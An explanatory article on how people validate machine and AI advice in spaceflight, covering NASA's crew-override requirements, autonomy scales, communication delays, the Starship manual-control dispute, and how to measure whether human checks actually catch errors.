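# Human validation of AI advice in spaceflight: who decides, and whether the check catches errors

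## When a machine advises and a person approves: the basics in spaceflight

Spacecraft and their control rooms depend on software to detect and diagnose faults, plan rover routes, and compute manoeuvres that keep satellites clear of debris. On many missions this output is only advice, and it has no effect until someone accepts it. Validation here means that a person checks and approves such advice before anyone acts on it, though engineers also use the word for testing software before flight. Whoever can put a choice into effect, or stop it, holds decision authority. Space agencies rely on validation to catch the software's mistakes, and how well it does so has to be measured.

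### One decision from start to finish

One morning in June 2025, about 20 flight controllers in Houston rehearsed a decision for Artemis II, the NASA mission that carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. They had to decide whether to fire the engine that would send the Orion capsule toward the Moon, committing the crew to a nine-day journey. Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* describes the rehearsal. Engineers had planted faults in a simulated Orion, and a computer compared its data with the values expected at that point in the flight and listed every deviation as a caution or a warning. The computer used rule-based software without machine learning.

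One warning listed one of Orion's four batteries as "degraded" after a temperature spike. The controller for mechanical and power systems questioned the warning, so controllers masked the sensor, flipped a circuit breaker and watched to see whether the battery would recharge. It did, so the reading was a false alarm and the warning came off the list. A nitrogen leak in the main engine's tank was harder to dismiss. The propulsion officer reasoned that the engine needed to fire only once and had enough pressure for that, but the flight director wanted to know how the loss would affect the crew's options for getting home later. The flight dynamics officers estimated the chance of hitting a piece of debris at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, compared that with the mission rules, and recommended "go".

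The flight director then polled the room, heard "go" from each position and announced the decision. The capsule communicator, the one controller who talks to the astronauts, relayed it to them. The big screen showed Orion's solar arrays folding in to brace for the burn.

In the battery case, the approval consisted of a second diagnosis, using a test that the warning software had not run. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) lists what a flight controller weighs: how soon a fault takes effect, the next worst outcome, a possible common cause, and confirming cues. The recharging battery was a confirming cue, and the flight director's question about the nitrogen concerned the next worst outcome. Vera notes that written response procedures are only "one failure deep", so people supply the rest if they have the time and the data.

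### Who approves what

At NASA, the flight director makes the final decision in the control room. "Nothing happens in the room without FLIGHT's 'Go,'" a flight director told Smithsonian Magazine. Each controller assesses one system and recommends what to do.

More than 80 experts on the ground monitor data from the International Space Station (ISS) each day, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. The station's crew typically cannot see that telemetry. Astronauts carry out troubleshooting steps at the ground's direction, and controllers sometimes command the vehicle during a diagnosis without the crew's awareness. The astronaut is therefore seldom the main validator on the ISS. Crews do keep powers of their own, including the override that NASA requires on crewed spacecraft, which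 lets a person replace, block or reverse what the machine proposed or did.

On uncrewed missions, other people validate the advice. Rover planners approve a drive plan before it goes to Mars, as they did in December 2025, when an AI system proposed the waypoints. For satellites, on-call analysts examine each serious conjunction (a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit) and, depending on the operator, either recommend or approve an avoidance manoeuvre.

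### Three arrangements of authority

With a human in the loop, the machine does not act until a person approves. The Houston rehearsal worked this way. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under pre-authorisation, people approve limits and conditions in advance, and the machine decides within them without further approval. *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives an example from 2022, when the AEGIS software on NASA's Perseverance rover picked rocks for an instrument to observe, following scientific objectives that the mission team had specified.

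The arrangements differ most clearly when nobody responds. A machine that needs approval waits, while one under supervision continues. A pre-authorised machine continues within its limits and needs new permission to go beyond them.

Real missions mix human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), a scale for uncrewed craft, a Level 2 spacecraft can submit its plans for handling faults to the ground for evaluation, modification and approval, which puts a human in the loop. At Level 4, the spacecraft carries out its own mission plans and reports the results. The companion paper, *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), describes a Level 3 in between, where the craft handles its own faults without asking but still submits mission plans for approval. Level 4 looks like a human on the loop, except that the ground reviews the machine's decisions "on a regular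 schedule", so a review may come too late to prevent damage.

### The scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out the best-known scale of authority, which has ten levels of automation. In the version later authors usually repeat, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is validation in the sense used here. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. It informs the person only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

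A single scale of automation cannot describe a system that is highly automatic in one respect and not at all in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the Houston rehearsal, machines did nearly all of the information gathering and the folding of the arrays, people and machines shared the analysis, and the flight director chose the action. Approval comes between choosing and acting, but the approver may depend on the same machine for the first two stages, which weakens the check. If a sensor is wrong and the approver sees only that sensor, approval provides no check on the error.

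European missions use a different scale. The current operability standard of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2025) covers uncrewed spacecraft and defines four levels based on how the craft executes its mission.

- **E1, real-time control from the ground.** The craft itself has only a limited capability, for safety. The nearest match among the cases here is crewed: the ISS procedures which, according to Buckland and colleagues, ground controllers execute entirely by themselves.
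- **E2, pre-planned operations.** The craft stores commands and runs them on schedule. Low-orbit satellites with ordinary ground-based planning fit this level. Wörle and Lenzen, of the German space operations centre, point out the drawback: a response to something the satellite detects takes at least the next two ground-station contacts.
- **E3, adaptive operations.** Events on board trigger prepared responses. Wörle and Lenzen designed the VAMOS experiment, for Germany's FireBIRD mission, to react in this way to telemetry readings and detected events, with the onboard part kept deliberately simple.
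- **E4, goal-oriented operations.** The craft replans in pursuit of a goal. NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite did this, as Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, recounts: its software detected eruptions, floods and ice break-up, planned a response and generated the commands.

On this scale, a person approves a list of commands at E2 but a goal at E4, and nobody knows in advance exactly which low-level commands will follow from that goal. ADE's *Autonomy in Space Systems*, from a European robotics project, makes the same point about autonomous explorers generally. Under the standard, the ground must still be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and a spacecraft in safe mode, a protective state after a serious fault, returns to normal work only under ground control.

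### Distance and time

Whether someone on Earth can validate a decision at all is partly a matter of arithmetic. Data take a time *d* to arrive, the person takes a time *c* to check them, and the command takes *d* again to travel back. If the decision is due within a time *T*, validation from Earth requires

2*d* + *c* < *T*

and a working radio link throughout. Putting the human on the loop does not get round this, since an order to stop has to make the same trip before the harm is done.

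The one-way signal delay, *d*, is 1.3 seconds for the Moon. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) gives 22 minutes for Mars at its farthest, and Eurasia Review gives a range of roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. A question and its answer can therefore spend more than 40 minutes in transit, in addition to the time people need to think about the problem.

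Sometimes a spacecraft has no link to Earth. On 6 April 2026 Artemis II passed behind the Moon and lost all voice and telemetry for about 40 minutes, including during its closest approach. Hindustan Times' *Why was there a 40-minute blackout in NASA's Artemis II mission?* explains that the crew followed pre-planned procedures while Orion navigated by itself. Four days later, during re-entry, the hot plasma around the capsule cut the link again. A capsule falling through the atmosphere can't stop and wait for instructions, as a rover in trouble usually can.

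Even when there is a link, there can be little time. Dobrijevic (2026) reports in *'Cabin leak suspected'* that the Artemis II crew received a warning of a possible cabin leak 15 minutes before the burn to the Moon. Landings leave even less time. For these, according to Casasco, the European Space Agency (ESA) currently plans only for diverts that engineers have allocated in advance.

| Decision | Time available | Who can validate it | Source |
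|---|---|---|---|
| Divert during a landing | Seconds | Nobody in real time; people set the limits beforehand | Casasco |
| Burn to the Moon after a leak warning | 15 minutes | Crew and ground | Dobrijevic |
| Response to a fault behind the Moon | Up to 40 minutes without contact | Crew only | Hindustan Times |
| Urgent repair on a crewed ship at Mars | Possibly less than one exchange with Earth | Crew only | Wu and Vera |
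| Routine running of a deep-space probe | Typically 10 days or more without contact | Ground, before and after | ECSS |

NASA worries most about the situation in the Mars row. Buckland and colleagues found that the ISS has averaged 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by experts on the ground, with three to four a year when the station was new. At the average rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. A crew of four, helped by whatever software is on board, would have to do the work that more than 80 specialists do now. They would depend on machine advice more than any earlier crew and have fewer ways to check it.

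### Rule-based automation and AI

Many of the systems described so far follow fixed rules, such as raising an alarm or switching to the spare unit when a reading passes a limit. Automation here means the use of a machine to do any task that people once did, so it includes these systems. AI is narrower and means systems that plan, diagnose or learn, from the model-based planner on Earth Observing-1 to the generative model behind the Mars waypoints. Usage varies. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, counts any system that performs tasks typically associated with human intelligence. Casasco, who heads an ESA section for guidance and control, separated the two ideas on a slide that read "AUTONOMY ≠ AI", and a spacecraft can act alone for days without any learned component.

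A controller can check a fixed rule's alarm by looking up the limit and the reading that crossed it, and ECSS requires that the ground have access to such parameters. A learned model may have no limit to look up, and Casasco lists explainability and verifiability among the unsolved problems of using machine learning in mission-critical systems. Evidence that people catch a warning system's errors is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a language model's.

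### Four outcomes, and the question they raise

Advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. Usually the advice is right and the person accepts it. The purpose of validation is to reject wrong advice, and the detection rate is the share of wrong advice that the person notices. Accepting wrong advice is called a commission error. Rejecting right advice wastes time, fuel or chances to do science, and occasionally reduces safety.

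In 2020, just after a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule separated from its rocket, an alert reported that the thermal control system had failed. The only instruction in the procedure for that failure was to begin an emergency return to Earth. The pilot, Victor Glover, opened the procedure but noticed that other numbers on the display showed normal cooling. The commander called the ground, and the alert turned out to come from a transient reading, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The crew went on to the space station. The procedure did not include a check, and the crew avoided an unnecessary return because Glover looked at a second source of data.

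A different mistake, the omission error, occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. This fits the same scheme if we treat the machine's silence as advice that all is well, which the person wrongly accepts. Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The jobs themselves may encourage this bias. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described operators with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Automation bias is invisible while the advice is right, because careful and careless approvals have the same result.

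Judging validation requires knowing both how often it stops wrong advice and how often it refuses right advice, because neither number means much alone. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans and 10 are wrong. A validator who stops 7 of the 10 and also refuses 2 percent of the good plans turns down about 27 plans, about 20 of them good. That validator decides correctly in just under 98 percent of cases, while someone who approves every plan without reading it is correct in 99 percent but lets all 10 errors through.

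## What rules and contracts say about who decides

NASA settles most questions of decision authority years before launch, in safety standards, contracts and design reviews. Its rules on human-rating, which is the process of certifying that a vehicle is safe enough to carry people, require crewed NASA spacecraft to provide a way to override automation. These rules cover automation in general and have no separate provisions for software that plans or learns.

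### The override requirement, clause by clause

The technical rules are in NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA (2023) approved in December 2023. Under Requirement 4.4.2, designers must let the crew manually override "higher level software control and automation", including the automatic start of an abort, provided the switch to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

The spacecraft must be designed to allow an override, but no astronaut has to use it. The right to override belongs to the crew, which NASA defines as the people on board trained to monitor, operate or control the vehicle, so a passenger without duties does not have it. A separate requirement, 4.4.3, gives controllers on Earth remote control where that is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort.

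NASA defines overriding as taking precedence over the system's control functions, and manual control as bypassing the automation to control the vehicle directly. A button that only made the software recalculate would not qualify. The term "higher level" limits the right to override to decisions about the vehicle as a whole, such as a change of mode or configuration. Elsewhere in the standard, NASA notes that an astronaut probably could not work the individual valves that meter propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several of them together.

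An abort is a forced early return to Earth, so the crew must be able to stop the software from ending the mission. The last clause makes an exception only when the handover to the crew would itself cause a catastrophic event, which means the death or permanent disability of someone on board, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either. For example, designers may leave out the override if a rocket would break up in the seconds a pilot needs to take over. The exception does not cover poor decisions the crew makes after a safe handover.

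Before flight, the programme and NASA's Technical Authorities decide together how to implement the requirement and record the result in the vehicle's certification plan. The Technical Authorities are officials who oversee safety independently of the programme and with separate funding. Because the decision is made before flight, nobody on board has to work out whether the exception holds.

NASA explains under requirement 4.3.5 why it wants a human backstop. Engineers can rarely prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, which includes producing wrong outputs, so the vehicle needs some way to limit the harm. The standard also requires the vehicle to survive at least one inadvertent action by an astronaut or a controller, even when another system has already failed.

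### Flying by hand, aborting, and managing without Earth

A neighbouring requirement, 4.5.1, gives the crew manual control of the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (its orientation). NASA adds that limiting the crew to choices offered by the automated guidance is "not a valid implementation of manual control". Letting the crew approve a computer's suggestion or pick from its list therefore does not meet the requirement on its own.

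The rule on manual control has its own exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch. During this phase, the rocket must stay very close to its planned path to avoid breaking up or overheating, so a pilot could only follow the guidance.

Launch aborts are the clearest case of NASA giving a decision to a machine. The vehicle must monitor its rocket and start an abort by itself when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because there is too little time for anyone to approve one. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start an abort too, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

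NASA requires a human on the loop when an uncrewed craft approaches a crewed one. The crew must be able to watch the approaching craft's path and send it at least three basic commands: hold, continue and break away.

Requirement 4.3.9 says that any function whose failure would be catastrophic must work without mission control, in case the spacecraft loses contact with Earth. The standard uses "autonomous" to mean independent of Earth, so a spacecraft that its crew flies entirely by hand could count as autonomous. NASA's software handbook page *HR-39* also covers a crew that is absent or incapacitated, and requires the vehicle to make itself safe without anyone's help. A crewed spacecraft must therefore let its crew intervene, but also be able to protect them if they can't act.

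### Which document binds a programme

These technical requirements used to be chapter 3 of NASA directive NPR 8705.2, now in revision C, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017). NASA's policy now keeps technical requirements out of directives, so the agency moved them into the new standard without changing their substance. The move left some inconsistencies, including a note on launch aborts that refers readers to paragraph 4.3.2 for the power to block an abort, although that paragraph now concerns emergency equipment.

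The directive still governs certification, so a programme under it needs both documents. A NASA list of directives gives revision C an end date of July 2025, but the agency often revalidates directives beyond their end dates.

A third document, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), covers crewed vehicles that travel beyond low Earth orbit and fall outside the directive, such as a lunar lander that NASA buys from a company. The Orion capsule and its rocket remain under NPR 8705.2. The document repeats the override requirement almost word for word and adds a requirement for leaving the Moon. Once the ascent has begun, the vehicle must be able to complete it without help from the crew or from Earth, because the crew might react too slowly or the forces of the ascent might temporarily incapacitate them. The crew may still override the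 manoeuvre.

Programmes can ask for a waiver from any of these requirements. Under the deep-space rules, the head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse the waiver and is accountable for the risk. Four other officials must agree: the chief of safety and mission assurance, the chief engineer, the chief health and medical officer, and the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.

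### The Crew Dragon waiver and the Starship dispute

NASA has already waived manual control once for SpaceX, for the Crew Dragon capsules, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried people. Crews still had authority under the waiver. In 2020, after a false alert about their cooling system, astronauts rejected the machine's diagnosis and declined to begin an emergency return, which did not require flying the capsule by hand.

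SpaceX's next crewed vehicle for NASA is a version of its Starship that will land astronauts on the Moon. SpaceX and Blue Origin each design and build a lander under a fixed-price contract, while NASA remains responsible for crew safety, according to *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, a report by NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). NASA can influence the companies' designs.

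NASA requires an option for manual control in every phase of the lander's flight, but NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the requirement. The OIG's report on the contracts (IG-26-004, 10 March 2026) found that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". The auditors warned that without a solution by the critical design review, after which changes become slow and expensive, the design might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or need late changes that would delay it further. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to request another waiver.

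The schedule adds to the pressure. NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026) quotes the finding that SpaceX's lander will not be ready for a June 2027 landing, and NASA is trying to speed up development for a 2028 landing. Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control, so the problem may not be limited to SpaceX.

The OIG's public accounts of the dispute do not give SpaceX's reasons, but NASA's own rules contain a good part of the case for automation. They assign launch aborts to software because people are too slow, and they require that an ascent from the Moon can be completed with the crew unconscious. If software must be able to bring an incapacitated crew up from the surface, it is reasonable to ask how much a manual mode would add during descent. The Crew Dragon waiver is also a precedent, since NASA accepted there that a flight record can make up for missing manual control.

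NASA bases its case on the standard, which lists control of the flight path as a fundamental element of crew survival. In NASA's view, the most robust form of that control is an independent system that bypasses whatever has failed. The case is stronger for Starship because it stands 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for the Apollo landers, and the OIG worried that it could tip over on the rough ground near the lunar south pole. NASA would have no way to rescue a stranded crew.

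The Crew Dragon precedent looks weakest on flight record. Starship will not have completed years of cargo landings on the Moon when astronauts first board. Its uncrewed demonstration need not carry life support, airlocks or the elevator, so the vehicle will differ in weight from the one the crew will use. A successful automatic landing would be evidence for the software, but only from one flight of a somewhat different vehicle.

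Manual control also has to work well enough to be useful. NASA requires crewed spacecraft to earn the top grades on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate how easily a craft handles, though it may accept a lower grade for a manoeuvre that is inherently difficult. Simulator trials would do more to settle the disagreement about Starship than further argument about what the requirement means. If astronauts could not reliably land it by hand in a simulator, a manual mode would satisfy the rule without protecting anyone. If they could, a waiver would be hard to justify.

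NASA agreed with the OIG's recommendation to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers. In late February, it had announced that Artemis III would become a test flight in Earth orbit in 2027 and that Artemis IV would make the first landing in 2028. The orbital flight will test rendezvous and docking, so it will add little evidence about landing. On 18 May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the two sides as disagreeing about the crew's ability to override automation during descent.

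### Dividing authority function by function

A rule such as 4.4.2 requires designers to let people intervene, but it does not specify how much of each task to automate. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a 2003 paper by Johnson Space Center engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, proposed a procedure for deciding this, called the Functional Level of Autonomy Assessment Tool (FLOAAT). The engineers tried it on software for the Orbital Space Plane, a crewed vehicle that NASA was then designing. The software would monitor a flight and replan it when something went wrong.

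The team sorted the software's functions into four types: observe, orient (analyse the data), decide and act. Each type has its own scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 8, where the computer does everything and shows the person nothing. For each function, designers answer 35 questions, most of them on a five-point scale. Some questions are about how far people would trust the automation, for instance whether they could understand how it works. Others are about costs and benefits, such as the expected number of lines of code or the time available for the task. High answers favour automation on some questions and count against it on others, which makes it harder to steer the result.

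A weighted formula turns the answers into two numbers. The trust limit is the highest level of automation that people would accept, and the cost/benefit limit is the level that makes best use of the money. The designers adopt the lower number:

level = min(trust limit, cost/benefit limit)

The function "Go for Deorbit Ignition" is the command to start the burn that drops a spacecraft out of orbit. Its trust limit came out at 5.32 and its cost/benefit limit at 4.63. The lower figure sets the level, although people would have trusted the computer with slightly more. On the scale for "act" functions, the computer waits for a person's approval at level 3. At level 4 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a fixed time, and at level 5 the time for the veto depends on the circumstances. Read literally, 4.63 means that the spacecraft would start the burn by itself unless someone stopped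 it, so the human would be on the loop for one of the most consequential commands of the flight.

| Function | Type | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Level | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out an abort on the launch pad | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 | Computer acts; people can override afterwards |
| Start the deorbit burn | Act | 5.32 | 4.63 | 4.63 | Computer acts unless a person vetoes in time |
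| Select a landing site | Decide | 4.09 | 3.75 | 3.75 | Person and computer both rank the options |
| Diagnose the impact of a degraded system | Orient | 4.71 | 2.88 | 2.88 | Both contribute analysis; a person interprets it |

Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the formula, so a score of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. They advised using the scores mainly to compare functions. The answers are also opinions, so the team suggested averaging those of several people with different backgrounds. The comparisons look sensible. Across the 137 functions they scored, those used during ascent tended to be the most automated, because time is short. The "decide" functions tended to be the least automated, which the team attributed to NASA's long habit of leaving decisions to people.

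The tool accounts for an override rule with a single yes-or-no question. If people must be able to override a function, the tool rules out any level that would prevent it, which on the "act" scale is only level 8. At levels 6 and 7, people can override the computer only after it has acted, which doesn't help if the action is an irreversible engine burn.

### Moving approval before launch, or removing it

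People have begun to hand the decision to destroy a stray rocket entirely to computers. Traditionally, a range safety officer on the ground watches the rocket's track and sends a destruct command if it threatens populated areas. With autonomous flight termination, a computer on the rocket compares its position and speed with limits that safety staff loaded before launch, and triggers the destruction itself if the rocket breaks them. This is pre-authorisation, so there is no officer to question a mistake in the limits or the tracking data during the flight. The advantage is that the system does not depend on a radio link or a person's reaction time.

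If a crewed rocket has a destruct system, NASA requires the spacecraft to start its abort automatically when it receives the destruct command, and the destruction must wait long enough for the capsule to get away. An automatic decision to destroy the rocket thus triggers an automatic abort. An astronaut who blocked the abort would still be on the rocket when it exploded, so the exception in 4.4.2 could matter here.

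Operators of uncrewed missions can leave more decisions to software because there is no crew whose rights need protecting. NASA's plans for Gateway, a small station near the Moon, required it to run for up to 21 days without ground contact when no crew was aboard (Frank, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*). AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to launch its Autonomy-1 mission in 2027 and send it no commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). People would therefore make their last decisions about the mission before separation.

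Operators can gather evidence for such a step with a shadow-mode trial. The AI receives live data and makes decisions, but people still control the spacecraft, and engineers compare the two sets of choices. Because the spacecraft doesn't act on the AI's decisions, engineers can find common errors safely.

Rare errors are harder to find. If an AI makes 300 independent decisions in shadow mode without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The trial also doesn't test how the AI handles the results of its own choices, because when it disagrees with the operators, the spacecraft follows the operators' decision and the AI's next decision starts from the situation they created. Someone also has to investigate each disagreement to find out who was right.

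### The right to override and the means to use it

An astronaut with a working override still has to notice that the machine is wrong, know what to do instead and have time to do it. NASA's rules address some of these needs. According to the standard, manual control is unsafe without telemetry, displays, video, instruments or windows to show the crew what the vehicle is doing, and engineers must check in a cockpit that these are adequate. The vehicle must also alert the crew to faults in critical systems, but this does not help when the software computes a bad trajectory without detecting anything unusual.

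NASA's wider human-factors standard, NASA-STD-3001, addresses machine advice more directly. In an overview of the standard's human-rating items, NASA lists an override and shut-down capability alongside requirements on the status of automation, the clarity of decision aids and notification of their limitations. A crew that knows when a decision aid is unreliable has a reason to check it then.

In the FLOAAT questionnaire, designers assess how much a person must understand to tell when an override is necessary, and whether that person could then come up with a solution. In one of its examples, a tool returns 15 where the operator expects 0.8. Almost anyone who knew the expected value would override the tool, but they would probably accept a result of 0.9, which might be just as wrong.

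A crew may have too little time to use its right to override an automated system. Requirement 4.4.2 gives automated abort initiation as its first example of something the crew must be able to override, but NASA automates launch aborts because a failing rocket leaves no time for a human decision. In practice, the crew could override an automatic abort only by blocking it before they knew whether they would need it. The Artemis II crew were in a far better position to question a machine because they had 15 minutes between a cabin-leak warning and their engine burn.

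NASA grades how well a spacecraft handles when astronauts fly it by hand. Requirement 4.4.2 does not set a similar grade for how often or how quickly astronauts must recognise that the automation is wrong.

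## How likely a human check is to catch an error: the theory

A simple model shows what a grade for recognising a machine's errors would have to measure. A validator stops wrong advice only by examining the evidence behind it, noticing the fault and then acting. If a fault counts as detected only when the validator acts on it, the detection rate is the product of three probabilities:

detection rate = P(examines) × P(notices, if examined) × P(acts, if noticed)

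The formula holds for a rule-based alarm and for a language model's plan alike, although the probabilities may be very different.

### A worked example

The numbers are again invented, with 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000. This time the validator examines 40 percent of the recommendations, notices 70 percent of the faults in those, and acts on every fault noticed. The detection rate is 0.4 × 0.7 × 1, or 28 percent, so the validator stops about 3 of the wrong recommendations and lets about 7 pass. The validator also rejects 0.5 percent of the correct recommendations, or about 5.

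| Validator | Wrong advice stopped (of 10) | Right advice refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| The one in the example | about 3 | about 5 | 99.2% |
| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses only good advice | 0 | 10 | 99.0% |

All four validators approve at least 99 percent, and the one who stops no errors has the same approval rate as the perfect one. A high approval rate therefore cannot show whether validation works. A high refusal rate cannot show this either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about corrections to AI output and recommends reading such rates together with reviews of individual cases.

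The check in the example makes a modest difference to anyone who relies on the approved advice. A recommendation is wrong 1 time in 100 before the check, and an approved recommendation is wrong about 1 time in 140.

Because the probabilities multiply, the detection rate cannot exceed the smallest of them. Training the validator to notice every fault would raise the rate only to 40 percent, while examining every recommendation at the present level of skill would raise it to 70 percent. The share examined must be measured among the wrong recommendations, so a validator with a good sense of which plans are risky can catch more than 28 percent of errors without reading more plans.

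An experiment with an AI coding agent shows how a human check can fail at each step. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which some of the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In 65 of 71 such cases, the participants did more than run the mandatory check, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, which brought the total fixed to 39 percent.

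Participants missed defects mostly because their checks could not have revealed them. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again might not have shown this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In the second half of the session, participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but they caught more defects because their checks were better suited to revealing them.

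These tasks were short and low-stakes, and the rate varied from 8 to 75 percent depending on the defect, so 39 percent is not a reliable estimate for a control room. The participants' confidence is more worrying for mission control, because in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A flight director who asks a controller "are you sure?" may therefore learn little about whether the controller has missed an error.

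### What a few cases can show

If a process fails with probability *p* each time, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible after such a run, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce the run only 5 percent of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The two AI-planned Mars drives of December 2025 both succeeded, but two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 78 percent. The drives alone therefore prove very little about how reliable such planning is, though engineers also had other evidence. They prove even less about the human check, because a sound plan contains no errors for it to catch.

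Even a large amount of routine work has the same weakness. In the invented example, the log would show about 8 refusals, and an investigation could establish that 3 were justified. The 7 errors the validator approved would look like any other approvals until something went wrong and someone traced the cause. Without counting those 7, nobody can work out that the validator caught only 3 of the 10 errors.

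Testers can get round this by planting errors. Where natural errors are too rare, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends putting known errors into otherwise verified cases and counting how many the reviewers find. If validators catch all of 30 planted errors, their detection rate is above about 90 percent, at the same level of confidence. If they miss one, that lower limit falls to about 85 percent. At the error rate in the example, it would take about 3,000 recommendations to produce 30 natural errors.

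The test must include sound cases too, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Gan and Gan combine the two results in the sensitivity index of signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases refused)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of zero. In an illustration with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of *d′* at about 0.25. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one, but not to track a slow loss of skill.

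The index *d′* separates a validator's skill from their willingness to refuse. Among the plans they examine, the invented validator catches 70 percent of faults and refuses 1.25 percent of sound plans, which gives a *d′* of about 2.8. If the validator became more suspicious and refused 5 percent of the sound plans examined, with the same *d′*, they would catch about 87 percent of the faults in examined plans but refuse about 20 sound plans instead of 5. The overall detection rate would still be only 35 percent, because most of the plans would remain unread.

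Planted errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error that testers thought to plant, but they are a poor guide to how well people would detect a fault that nobody has imagined. A planted error must also never reach a real spacecraft, which is a good reason to plant errors in a simulator, as engineers did for the Artemis II rehearsal in Houston.

### Independent checks and shared data

Missions often add a second check, such as another reviewer or a simulation. Suppose two checks each catch 70 percent of errors. If they are independent, the second catches 70 percent of what the first missed, and 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of the errors remain. If both rely on the same data or simulator, they may miss exactly the same errors, which would leave 30 percent, as many as with one check.

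Real pairs of checks usually fall somewhere in between. Imagine that 20 of every 100 errors in rover plans come from mistakes in a terrain map, and that every check uses this map and so misses those 20. Each check catches 70 of the other 80 errors, or 87.5 percent. Two checks together leave about 21 errors, and three leave about 20. Further checks with the same map are nearly useless, but a new photograph of the ground might expose some of the remaining errors. Victor Glover had separate evidence of this kind in 2020, when other readings on the display contradicted the alert about Crew Dragon's cooling.

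Using one AI to check another carries the same risk. Gan and Gan give the case of a human reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, puts the effect of shared models into a formula for the chance that someone can establish an AI's failure:

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ)

θ₀ is the chance when the checking system and the system that produced the work have nothing in common. ξ measures how far they draw on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors that such systems have in common. If θ₀ is 70 percent, the two systems share one model completely and half of the errors are common, the chance falls to 35 percent. Bauer's parameters are calibrated guesses, but mission planners can apply the principle without them by asking what each check would show if the main data source were wrong.

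### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A validator has to decide how suspicious a plan must look before refusing it. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. The validator should refuse when the evidence is likelier under wrong advice than under right advice by more than this factor:

(right advice ÷ wrong advice) × (cost of refusing right advice ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice)

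If half of all plans are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the factor is 1, and a validator with a *d′* of 2.8 catches about 92 percent of the faults in the plans examined. If 1 plan in 100 is wrong, the factor is 99, and the same validator, with the same skill, catches about 39 percent. Even a diligent validator will let more bad plans through after learning that most plans that look slightly odd are fine.

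The threshold can move back if accepting a wrong plan does more harm than refusing a right one. If it does 99 times as much harm, the factor returns to 1 and the detection rate to 92 percent. People don't set their thresholds by formula, but the calculation is a reason to tell validators plainly that losing a rover is much worse than wasting a day.

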